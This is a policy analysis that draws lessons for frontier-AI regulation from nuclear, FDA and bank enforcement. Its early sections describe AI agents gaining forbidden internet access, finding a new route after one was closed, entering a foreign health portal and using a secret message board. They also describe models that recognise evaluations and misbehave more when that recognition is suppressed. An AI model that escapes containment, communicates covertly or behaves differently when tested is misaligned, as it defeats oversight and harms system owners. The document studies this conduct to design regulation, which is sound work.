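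The shorter deadline would help less than it seems, because it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. The alert of 19 July came 54 days after OpenAI's agents first got unintended internet access. If the law had covered the incident and the clock had started with that alert, the report would have been due by day 69 under a 15-day deadline and by day 56 under a 48-hour one. The definition of discovery matters more, because one OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May. If the clock had started then, a 48-hour deadline would have produced a report around the beginning of June, weeks before the attack. Developers would object, correctly, that one engineer may not understand what he or she has seen, but this deadline would give companies a strong reason to pass such observations to someone who does.

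A wider duty would produce many trivial reports, as the more than 80 cases OpenAI has already reported suggest, so officials would need something like the NRC's colours to sort them. More reports would not necessarily mean more danger. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear plants made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but had no effect on how much care they took over safety.

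Victims also need to be told about incidents. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company was slow to tell the Australian government. SB 53 would not have solved this, because it sends incident reports to a Californian emergency office and doesn't require a developer to warn the organisation whose system its model entered. Nuclear power had a similar problem in 1986, when the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Within months, governments had agreed a convention that requires a country to notify other countries promptly if an accident may send radiation across their borders. AI has no equivalent convention, although an agent can enter a foreign computer in seconds.

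### Protecting the people who speak up

Peach Bottom shows how valuable one informant can be. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed an agent using a secret message board would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and it is far from clear that the summer's failures were illegal.

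The November report recommends extending protection to contractors and former employees. Contractors matter because developers use outside firms for sensitive work, as Anthropic did for its cybersecurity tests. American nuclear law already protects contractors' workers. Former employees can often speak more freely, but they may fear losing company shares or being sued over confidential information.

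Protecting employees from dismissal doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow up on their tips. The NRC could check the tip about Peach Bottom because it had inspectors at the plant and the right to question the operators. An AI agency that receives a tip about Tarn's missing test would need the same access to Tarn's site and staff, preferably before the company learns about the tip and alters its records.

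### Models that recognise a test

Operators at Peach Bottom could see inspectors coming, and AI evaluators can face a similar problem because the model itself may recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. The models dated from early 2025, and newer ones may well be better at telling tests from real use.

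There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. The EU can make a provider switch off its logging, which keeps the company from adapting to an evaluation but doesn't stop the model from recognising one.

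A model that breaks into a computer during a test has still shown that it can do so and sometimes will. Good behaviour during a test is much weaker evidence, because the model may have detected that it was being tested. A regulator should therefore also examine logs from ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of an evaluation for the model to detect.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

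American reactors are about 42 years old on average, and their basic designs hardly change. Inspectors can spend years learning how one plant works, and when they find cracks at one reactor, they know that similar reactors elsewhere may have them too. A frontier developer may replace its best model within months and change the surrounding software every day, so an inspector's knowledge goes out of date much faster.

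There are also only around 95 reactors, all at fixed sites. A developer may have few offices, but its models run in many data centres and act on other people's computers. Two resident inspectors could get to know Tarn's safety team well and still not know what Heron is doing for a customer in Singapore.

The biggest difference from nuclear power is speed. Corrosion at Davis-Besse took years and left rust, which gave inspectors many chances to notice it. After OpenAI closed one route to the internet on 5 July, its agents needed only three days to find another. Human inspectors who sample 5% of activities would probably miss something so brief. Software therefore has to do most of the monitoring, and officials have to check that the software works.

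In this respect an AI regulator has an advantage over the NRC. Models leave digital records, and software can search all of them, provided that the developer keeps them and hands them over unaltered. Officials can also measure the detection rate, d, directly. An inspector at Tarn could secretly stage 20 harmless escapes from a sandbox and count how many led to an alarm that somebody answered, whereas the NRC can't corrode a reactor to test whether anyone would notice. If 15 did, the estimated detection rate would be about 75%, though with only 20 trials the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 50% to 90%. Even this rough estimate would be more than anyone outside OpenAI knew about its monitoring in May.

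## Do firms keep their promises after approval? Evidence from medicines

Tarn has a strong reason to cooperate while it waits for permission to release a model. Once the model is on sale, the agency has to find a violation, prove it and perhaps withdraw a product that customers already use. Medicines regulators have faced this problem for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell, so its experience is a good test of whether control over approval makes companies behave well afterwards.

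### The FDA's tools, from a paused trial to a criminal charge

A company tests a new drug on people, usually in three phases of trials, and then applies for approval. The FDA's main tools follow roughly the same path:

- **Clinical hold:** A company must send the FDA its plans at least 30 days before it first gives a new drug to people. Officials can stop the trial before it starts or pause it later.
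- **Refusal of approval:** The FDA sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining what is missing. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of these letters. Analysts think companies have described their rejections more candidly since then, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*.
- **Inspection findings:** Inspectors visit a factory or trial site and leave a written list of problems, which the company normally answers within 15 working days.
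- **Warning letter:** The FDA publicly demands a correction. This can take a while. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes a letter to a pharmacy in September 2026 that relied on an inspection from November 2025.
- **Import ban:** Border officials detain a foreign factory's drugs without testing each shipment, until the company shows that it has fixed the problem.
- **Consent decree:** The company agrees to a court order, which may make it hire outside experts or stop production until the FDA is satisfied.
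- **Withdrawal of approval:** Selling the drug becomes unlawful, normally after the company has had the chance of a hearing.
- **Criminal prosecution:** Prosecutors can charge the company and, in some cases, executives who knew nothing about the violation.

The first two tools are powerful because any doubt counts against the company. Earlier in 2026 the FDA stopped Newron, an Italian company, from enrolling new American patients in a trial of a schizophrenia drug after a patient died suddenly. According to Ananthan's *US FDA flags four deaths in Newron's schizophrenia drug studies*, the agency later counted four deaths across all studies among patients who had taken the drug, against one among those given a placebo. Newron replied that investigators considered three of the four unrelated to the drug. But the FDA only had to point out that nobody could rule out a fatal heart rhythm, not prove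 that the drug had killed anyone.

Once a drug is approved, doubt about its safety tends to benefit the company. In 2000 a large trial found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, than among those taking an older drug. The FDA had no power to order a new warning, so it negotiated with Merck, and the label changed only in 2002. Merck voluntarily withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require new warnings and further studies. The agency still can't order a recall of most drugs, so it has to ask the manufacturer for one.

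Companies seem to carry out most of the studies they owe. A paper in JAMA Network Open, summarised in RAPS's *Study*, found that they had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs approved with such obligations. This is good evidence that firms don't forget their promises once they have approval. A likely reason is that each promise is for a specific study of a specific drug, and the company will need the same agency's approval for its next drug. But a completed study can still be years late, and somebody has to act on the result.

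### Late trial results and the fines that never came

Companies and universities have been much worse at meeting a more general duty to report trial results. The 2007 law requires the sponsors of many trials to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. A rule that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials it covers. The maximum fine had reached $12,103 a day by 2019, so a sponsor that was a year late risked a fine of about $4.4 million.

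DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's 2020 paper, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, covers every trial they could identify whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials (40.9%), and either on time or late for 63.8%. The researchers estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but it had collected none.

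After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting trial results on time were about three times those of sponsors such as universities and hospitals. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. The sponsors with the most registered trials had about twelve times the odds of those with the fewest. Much of the problem therefore looks like disorganisation rather than concealment. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since frontier developers can afford to hire people to track deadlines.

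The FDA has done only a little more since then. It sent 232 preliminary notices between 2013 and April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. By July the agency's list, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, contained eight formal notices and no fines. In October the FDA sent two more letters, to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). That would bring the number of formal notices to ten, apparently still without a fine.

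Sponsors that don't report trial results have little reason to fear a fine. In March 2026 the FDA identified more than 3,000 trials with apparently missing results, so its eight formal notices amounted to about one for every 400 trials. A sponsor that gets a notice has another 30 days to correct the problem before the FDA can fine it. The probability of punishment, p in the deterrence formula, is close to zero, so even a large fine deters little.

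One reason is that officials struggle to tell who is breaking the law. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* reports that officials must search each trial's files to establish whether the duty applies. The FDA estimates that 29.6% of the relevant results are missing, while a widely used independent tracker puts the figure at 21.5%. The FDA has also chosen not to impose fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, it cited its discretion when it rejected a petition asking for them.

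Instead, on 30 March the FDA sent automated reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors. DeVito and his co-authors had argued in 2020 that compliance would improve only when regulators routinely imposed fines. He is now more optimistic about reminders, saying in The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* that they might scare enough people into reporting. The FDA's list offers some support, since six of the eight cases show a response letter about four to ten months after the notice. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but it seems wasteful that the agency waited nine years after the rule took effect to send a mass email.

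DeVito and his colleagues could count violations only because the registry is public and lists each trial under its sponsor's name. California's annual reports on AI incidents will be anonymous, so outsiders won't be able to do the same for frontier developers. A public register that lists each developer's reporting deadlines but leaves out the confidential contents of the reports would solve much of this problem.

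### Makena: four years to act on a failed trial

Some drugs reach patients before anyone knows whether they help. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts evidence about an intermediate result that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the company promises to run a further trial to confirm that benefit. An AI regulator that had to rely on imperfect tests might well want a similar arrangement.

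Makena, a synthetic version of the hormone progesterone, received this kind of approval in February 2011 for preventing premature birth in women who had already had one. In the original trial of 463 women, 36% of those taking the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The confirmatory trial had about 1,700 women, and its results came out in 2019. In that trial, 11.0% of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo, and the babies in the Makena group were no healthier.

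The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval of Makena in October 2020. The manufacturer, later called Covis, asked for a hearing, which the FDA held two years later. Covis argued that the second trial had mostly enrolled women at lower risk, many of them in Russia and Ukraine. The agency's advisers still recommended withdrawal, according to Healio's *FDA requires withdrawal of preterm birth prevention drug approval* (2023). The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023 and, according to RAPS, refused to let Covis delay the decision and sell its remaining stock.

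Women had therefore used Makena for twelve years, including four after the trial failed. Fortune (2023) reported that Makena's withdrawal was the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug approved on promising early data off the market. In earlier cases, companies withdrew their drugs voluntarily once they knew an order was coming. This suggests that the threat of withdrawal usually works, but that a company willing to fight can gain years of sales. At $19 million a day, Tarn would earn about $17 billion over a delay as long as Makena's, which lasted 30 months from proposal to withdrawal, although few AI models stay competitive for that long.

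Congress changed the rules in December 2022, after the Makena hearing. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. By the date of approval, the agency must set conditions for the trial, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company must report progress every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is itself a violation. A faster withdrawal procedure replaces the formal hearing with written notice, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, a written appeal and public comment.

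These changes are sensible, especially starting the trial early, while the company still wants approval. But an approval doesn't lapse if the trial fails or is late, so officials must still decide to withdraw it. They can act much faster when patients are in danger. In August 2025 the FDA suspended the licence of Ixchiq, a chikungunya vaccine, with immediate effect after reports of serious side effects. Makena's main problem was that it didn't work, which seldom feels urgent.

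### Ranbaxy: invented data and an insider

An approval is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. To get a generic copy of an established medicine approved in the United States, a company mainly has to show that its version matches the original and stays stable in storage. Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug companies, invented some of this evidence for the cheap generics it sold there.

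In 2004, Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy executive, checked the company's data at his manager's request and found that staff had made up test results for drugs in dozens of countries. The manager took the findings to the board, which did little. Thakur resigned in 2005 and wrote to the FDA under a false name.

The FDA took over three years to impose its first serious sanction. Inspectors visited a Ranbaxy factory in Paonta Sahib in early 2006, and the agency sent a warning letter that summer. In September 2008 it banned imports of more than 30 drugs from that factory and another in Dewas. A consent decree followed in January 2012. Weeks earlier, the FDA had approved Ranbaxy's generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug and one of the best-selling medicines in history. The decision was legally defensible because Ranbaxy made the drug at a New Jersey factory that the import ban didn't cover, but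 it gave the company its most valuable American approval while it was settling a fraud case.

In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, three for substandard manufacturing and four for false statements, according to NDTV. The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). The $500 million total was about a fifth of Ranbaxy's annual sales, far above the 3% maximum under the EU's AI Act.

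Even so, it didn't end the misconduct. The FDA banned imports from a third Ranbaxy factory, in Mohali, four months after the plea. In January 2014 it acted against a fourth, in Toansa, where inspectors found that staff had repeated failed tests until they got acceptable results. Other companies haven't been fully deterred either. RAPS's *FDA cites Amazon and others for selling unapproved drugs* mentions recent warnings to drugmakers, including for falsified laboratory data.

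Inspectors would have found it very hard to detect the fraud without Thakur, because invented results look like real ones. He also had a financial reason to persist. The US False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud against public programmes and keep a share of the money recovered. Thakur received about $48.6 million, according to IndustryWeek's *US Fines Indian Drug Giant Ranbaxy $500 Million*. California's AI law protects some informants from retaliation but doesn't pay them. Such a reward would make it much easier to persuade an engineer to give up valuable company shares and report a falsified safety test.

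### Executives who didn't know

American food and drug law makes some executives liable for violations they neither ordered nor knew about. In the leading case, FDA inspectors in the early 1970s twice found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Its president, John Park, had received a letter about the first inspection and left the problem to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him, and the court fined him $250.

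The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors must show that the executive's position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They don't have to show that he intended the violation or knew about it. The executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. The maximum sentence for a first offence is a year in prison.

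Applying the Park rule to AI companies would make it easier to prosecute individuals in cases like OpenAI's missed warnings, where nobody may have known enough to be guilty of an ordinary crime. A prosecutor would only need to establish who had the authority to fix the monitoring, and managers could not avoid liability by staying ignorant.

The rule lets prosecutors imprison executives for violations they didn't know about. Prosecutors rarely use it, seemingly because they think this is unfair. In one of the harshest cases, two executives of an egg company each received three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Prosecutors charged nobody at Ranbaxy, even though some of its managers knew a great deal about its violations. The rule probably deters little if executives don't expect prosecutors to use it. For AI, fining executives or banning them from running a regulated company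 would be easier to justify than prison, so authorities would be more likely to do it.

### Does the FDA keep useful drugs from patients?

Critics of the FDA argue that it does much of its harm by rejecting drugs or taking too long to approve them. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after a 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. He estimated that patients lost more from having fewer new drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

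Supporters reply that some of the missing drugs would have been worthless, and that caution sometimes prevents disasters. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. American cases were rare because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

The best evidence on delay comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines. Approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while additional side effects took away at most 56,000. The critics were therefore right that delay had harmed patients, but much of the delay came from a shortage of staff, and the government could reduce it without dropping the approval requirement.

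Deadlines may push regulators to approve borderline products. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data, but the concern is plausible. An AI agency with 30 days to judge a model would face the same pressure, so it should be able to extend the deadline once if it publishes its reasons.

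### Fewer staff, more surprise visits

The FDA's follow-up work has become harder since 2025. That March, the government announced it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs. It promised to spare reviewers and inspectors, but the cuts included people who arranged inspectors' travel, and the agency later had to bring some staff back. Five people led its drug centre in 2025, some only as acting heads. Marty Makary, the commissioner who sent the trial reminders in March 2026, had left by June, according to National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026).

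A staff shortage is likely to hurt supervision more than approval, because companies pay fees for timely reviews and complain when decisions are late, while nobody complains about missed inspections. TranspariMED notes that the FDA told the magazine Undark it had sent the trial reminders by mass email because handling cases individually takes more resources.

In May 2025, however, the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories. It had often given them weeks of notice, while giving American factories none. More unannounced visits should make it harder for factories to stage compliance, if the agency has enough inspectors to make them.

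### What an AI regulator could borrow

The comparison with medicines is weakest where it depends on the product staying the same. A tablet sold in 2026 should have the same ingredients as the one the FDA approved in 2011, and the manufacturer needs permission for major changes. Tarn can alter Heron every week, so the approved version is soon replaced. The FDA and a drug company can also agree before a trial on what will count as success, such as fewer births before 35 weeks. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent for loss of control, which is one reason Carpenter and Ezell doubted that approval would suit frontier AI.

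The clinical hold carries over best to frontier AI. An agency could pause a training run or a risky test while Tarn explains an unexpected result, before any customer depends on the model. The agency should give its reasons in writing and answer Tarn's reply within 30 days, as the FDA generally has to. The main limitation is that the paused work may continue abroad. Newron could go on enrolling patients in other countries, and a developer with data centres in several countries might likewise move a paused training run.

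Conditions with deadlines would also work, and an AI agency could make them stricter than the FDA's. Suppose it lets Tarn release Heron on condition that Tarn studies 60 days of real use for signs of hacking and reports by day 90. If the report doesn't arrive, the permission expires automatically on day 91. Tarn would lose about $19 million for each day it was late, instead of profiting from the agency's slowness as Covis did. This works only if the agency reads the report promptly, because otherwise a company could submit a poor one and keep selling.

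A third tool worth copying is personal certification. *How to Get All Trials Reported* (Goldacre, 2015) recommended individual accountability for missing trials. At Tarn, the head of safety could sign a statement each quarter that the monitoring is on and that someone has tested it. New York's RAISE Act 2.0 contains a version of this. Certification would be most useful with a weaker form of the Park rule, under which an executive who could have restored the monitoring is liable for leaving it off, even if nobody told him it was off.

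Import bans would only partly work for AI. A government can block a foreign company's online service, though determined users will get around the block, and it can't stop model weights at a port. Withdrawal works for a model on Tarn's servers, perhaps better than for drugs, because Tarn can switch off every copy at once. It fails once Tarn has published the weights, because people can keep copying them, whereas pharmacies eventually ran out of Makena.

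## Are sanctions used against firms too important to close? Evidence from banking

Tarn could switch Heron off for every customer within minutes if a regulator ordered it to. But the regulator may hesitate to give that order if hospitals, software companies and government departments use Heron every day. Bank regulators face the same difficulty, because closing a large bank can hurt millions of people who did nothing wrong.

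### How bank supervisors escalate

An American bank needs a charter, which is a licence to operate, and officials go on examining it for as long as it exists. The largest banks have dedicated teams of supervisors. According to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, these teams meet managers regularly, read internal risk reports and examine particular subjects in depth. They also run the same examination at several banks to compare them. When they find a problem, they can respond in increasingly severe ways:

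- **Formal demand:** Supervisors send the bank a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the problem is urgent.
- **Lower rating:** They score the bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, cash position and exposure to markets from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). A poor rating can prevent the bank from buying competitors.
- **Private agreement:** The bank signs a memorandum of understanding that lists what it will fix.
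- **Public order:** The regulator publishes a binding order, often with a fine.
- **Limit on growth:** The bank keeps operating but can't get bigger.
- **Loss of the charter:** The bank has to close.

The first three are normally confidential. Secrecy stops customers from panicking and withdrawing their money, but it also keeps outsiders from pressing the bank to improve. An AI regulator would have less need for secrecy, because Tarn could still serve its remaining customers if others left.

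Regulators do close banks, and 157 American banks failed in 2010 alone. Nearly all of them were small and had run short of capital, so we can infer little from their closures about whether a regulator would close a large, profitable bank as a punishment.

### HSBC: charges filed, then postponed

According to the Justice Department's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, the large American subsidiary of HSBC, a British bank, put Mexico in its lowest risk category for money laundering from at least 2006 to 2009. The subsidiary failed to monitor more than $670 billion in transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank, and at least $881 million in drug money passed through it. HSBC also processed about $660 million in prohibited transactions for customers in countries under US sanctions, such as Iran and Sudan, partly by removing their names from payment messages.

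In December 2012 HSBC settled through a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors file criminal charges but put the case on hold, and they drop the charges if the company keeps certain promises for an agreed period. If the company breaks them, prosecutors can go ahead with the case, and the company has already admitted the facts. HSBC's agreement lasted five years and placed the bank under an independent monitor. The bank forfeited $1.256 billion and paid another $665 million in civil penalties, but prosecutors charged none of its executives. The payments totalled about five weeks of the bank's income, by an analyst's estimate quoted in the House Financial Services Committee Republican staff's *Too Big to Jail* (2016).

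The staff report uses internal Treasury emails to reconstruct why prosecutors held back. The Justice Department's money laundering section had recommended seeking a guilty plea from HSBC. On 10 September 2012, George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, warned the Federal Reserve and the Treasury that prosecuting such a bank could spread financial trouble to others. The next day, the regulator responsible for HSBC's American charter told prosecutors that after a guilty plea it would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the charter. British regulators replied that even the threat of revocation could cause a global financial disaster. In November, Attorney General Eric Holder offered the bank a deferred prosecution.

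He gave HSBC one week to take or leave the offer, but the bank negotiated for another month and got softer terms. In the first version, executives who failed a compliance review lost their whole bonus for the year. In the final version, this applied only to senior executives, who "could" lose it.

This account comes from one party's staff, the committee never adopted it, and the Justice Department withheld its own records. But the emails are fairly convincing, and Holder said much the same in March 2013, when he told the Senate that the size of some banks made it "difficult for us to prosecute them", although he said two months later that people had misconstrued him. The government also had no good estimate of the damage it feared. A Treasury official testified that the Justice Department had asked for one, but that the Treasury couldn't offer a meaningful assessment.

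The fear had some basis. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed after its conviction in 2002, and about 28,000 Americans lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

Later cases suggest that prosecutors were too cautious about HSBC. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2014, and neither lost its licence to operate in the United States nor caused a financial crisis. Regulators had decided in advance how they would respond to the pleas. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiracy to commit money laundering, paid about $3 billion and kept operating. Officials can therefore use conviction as a sanction if they ensure that it doesn't force the bank to close, but they still haven't shown that they would close a bank of this size for misconduct.

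It is hard to know how well the milder sanction worked. HSBC replaced most of its senior management, and prosecutors dropped the charges in December 2017. But an appeal court had ruled earlier that year that the monitor's report should stay secret, so outsiders couldn't check how much the bank had improved.

### Wells Fargo: seven years without growth

Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts that customers never asked for. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve responded by forbidding the bank to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, but it had to shrink one business to expand another. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) calls the cap an "unprecedented punishment".

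To get the cap on its growth lifted, the bank had to make its board more effective, improve its compliance and operational risk programmes, and have an outsider review the work, according to Wells Fargo (2025). It also agreed to replace four directors in 2018. The Federal Reserve voted unanimously to lift the cap on 30 May 2025 (Reg Report, *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo*, 2025) but kept the rest of the order in place. It ended the whole order only in March 2026, after a second outside review. The Federal Reserve (2026) said the repairs had taken "nearly a decade".

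The cap was expensive for Wells Fargo. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, an analysis by Risk Quantum, found that other large American banks increased their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8% over the period, while Wells Fargo's barely changed. If it had matched the slowest of them, it would have had about $360 billion more in assets by early 2025. If it had grown steadily to that level and earned 1% a year on the extra assets, it would have made about $13 billion more in profit over the seven years. That is more than four times the $3 billion it paid in 2020 to settle federal investigations of the fake accounts. This is a rough estimate, because the bank might have grown more slowly than its rivals anyway.

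The Federal Reserve kept this sanction on one of the country's four largest banks under both President Trump and President Biden. It could do so partly because customers kept their accounts and branches stayed open. Officials adjusted the cap when it threatened to hurt outsiders. In April 2020, they exempted emergency pandemic loans to small businesses so that Wells Fargo could make more of them.

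The cap was slower and less complete as a way to reform the bank. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee questioned the decision to lift it and listed penalties the bank had received while it was in place, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in the best interest of investment clients. These penalties suggest that limiting growth gives managers a stronger reason to satisfy the reviewers than to fix everything else. They don't prove that the cap failed, because a bank with more than 200,000 employees was always likely to break some rules.

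### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 open findings

Supervisors can also fail to escalate even when nobody thinks a firm is too important to punish. Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies, and its parent grew from about $50 billion in assets to more than $200 billion in a few years. The bank put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

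Supervisors had known about many of the bank's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve had sent it 54 formal findings since 2019, and 31 were still open when it failed. That was about three times the number at similar banks, according to American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. The Federal Reserve's own review gives this sequence:

| Date | What supervisors did |
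|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated the bank satisfactory overall and its liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals, as strong |
| November 2021 | Sent six findings about liquidity, considered lowering a rating and decided to wait |
| May 2022 | Sent three urgent findings about the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered the ratings and planned a memorandum of understanding |
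| December 2022 | Told senior officials that customers had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting the memorandum when the bank failed |

Officials spent nearly seven months drafting a confidential agreement, one of their milder tools. But according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the findings of May 2022 were serious enough to justify an enforcement action limiting the bank's risk-taking while it fixed the problems.

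Staff gave several reasons for waiting. Policymakers had pressed them to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. A different team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier, and supervisors were reluctant to contradict it. The bank was also profitable, and supervisors treated this as offsetting its poor risk management. An AI supervisor could easily make the same mistake with a developer whose models sell well and haven't yet hurt anyone.

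The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the reviewers had the benefit of hindsight and only about seven weeks to write their report. They were also judging their own institution, although none of them had supervised the bank directly. A separate investigation by the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2023) also found that officials had identified weaknesses but did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022.

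There is more dispute about the remedy. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had become distracted from the risks that matter most, so "tougher" supervision alone wouldn't help. The 31 open findings partly support this, since about half concerned computer systems, data and suppliers, while six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest rates. But supervisors issued the liquidity findings, which were about the right problem, 16 months before the failure, so better priorities wouldn't have been enough without a firmer response.

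Regulators could avoid such delays by making escalation automatic. For example, a serious finding that stays open for a year could lead to a public order unless a senior official signs a waiver. At Silicon Valley Bank, this rule would have produced an order on liquidity in November 2022. The order might still have come too late, because the bonds had already lost much of their value, but the bank would have had four months to raise money or find a buyer.

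### Do banks take fewer risks when supervisors are stricter?

Three studies examine how supervisors affect banks' behaviour. Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with others would be misleading. Each study therefore uses differences in supervision that are largely unrelated to the bank's condition.

Many American banks with state charters have a state and a federal supervisor, who take turns on a schedule fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this schedule to compare how the two rate the same bank. If one consistently gives lower ratings, the difference comes from the supervisor. The study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Federal supervisors lowered ratings about twice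 as often as state supervisors. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when federal supervisors were in charge. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, though other differences between states could explain part of that.

In a 2013 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues attributed the leniency to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and funding. They found no support for the idea that officials were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks. Even honest officials may therefore spare an AI company whose jobs and taxes their region needs. This is a reason to give an agency that covers a larger area some power over the largest developers, although California has sued OpenAI despite having a lot to lose if the company left.

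The second study concerns savings and loan associations, which take deposits and mainly make home loans. In the 1980s their supervisor in one region moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department left rather than move. Only two field agents remained for almost 500 institutions. At one examination each per week, they would have needed nearly five years to examine every institution. In 1986 the government sent 250 staff from other regions for six weeks of intensive examinations.

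Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared these institutions with others that had the same rules but kept their supervisors. The institutions without supervisors grew faster, made riskier loans and became more likely to fail. Those that failed also cost more, because officials took longer to close them. In a 2017 version, Kandrac and Schlusche reported that the additional risk-taking stopped after the outside examiners arrived. Similar institutions in the region with a different supervisor showed none of these patterns, so the region's economy probably doesn't explain them. This is strong evidence that rules need supervisors to enforce them, at least in an industry where government-insured deposits made risk-taking attractive.

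Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied banks that received extra supervision. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors concentrate on the largest banks in each. A bank can therefore be among the top five in its district while a bank of the same size elsewhere is not. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, reports that the top five receive 15% to 50% more supervisory hours. These banks had less risky loans, more stable results and less trouble in downturns than similar-sized banks outside the top five, and they didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

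This is encouraging because it suggests that closer supervision need not be costly for the firm. The study compares matched banks, so a district's leading banks could still differ from the others in ways it didn't measure. The extra supervision also seems to have achieved more than the random pollution inspections in Gujarat, probably because bank supervisors could choose what to examine and could demand corrections.

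### Are AI developers harder to close than banks?

The market for frontier models is more concentrated than American banking. Suppose three developers have equal shares and each uses 80% of its computing capacity. If a regulator closed one, the other two would each need to serve 50% more customers but would have room for only 25% more. Half of the closed company's customers would have no model until the others got more chips.

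Customers with simple needs could switch to another model in an afternoon, but a hospital that has spent six months checking how Heron summarises patient records would have to repeat much of that work. Governments are customers too. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A government that closed one of its suppliers would disrupt its own work, and officials in the departments that use the model would probably warn of this in private, as British officials did for HSBC.

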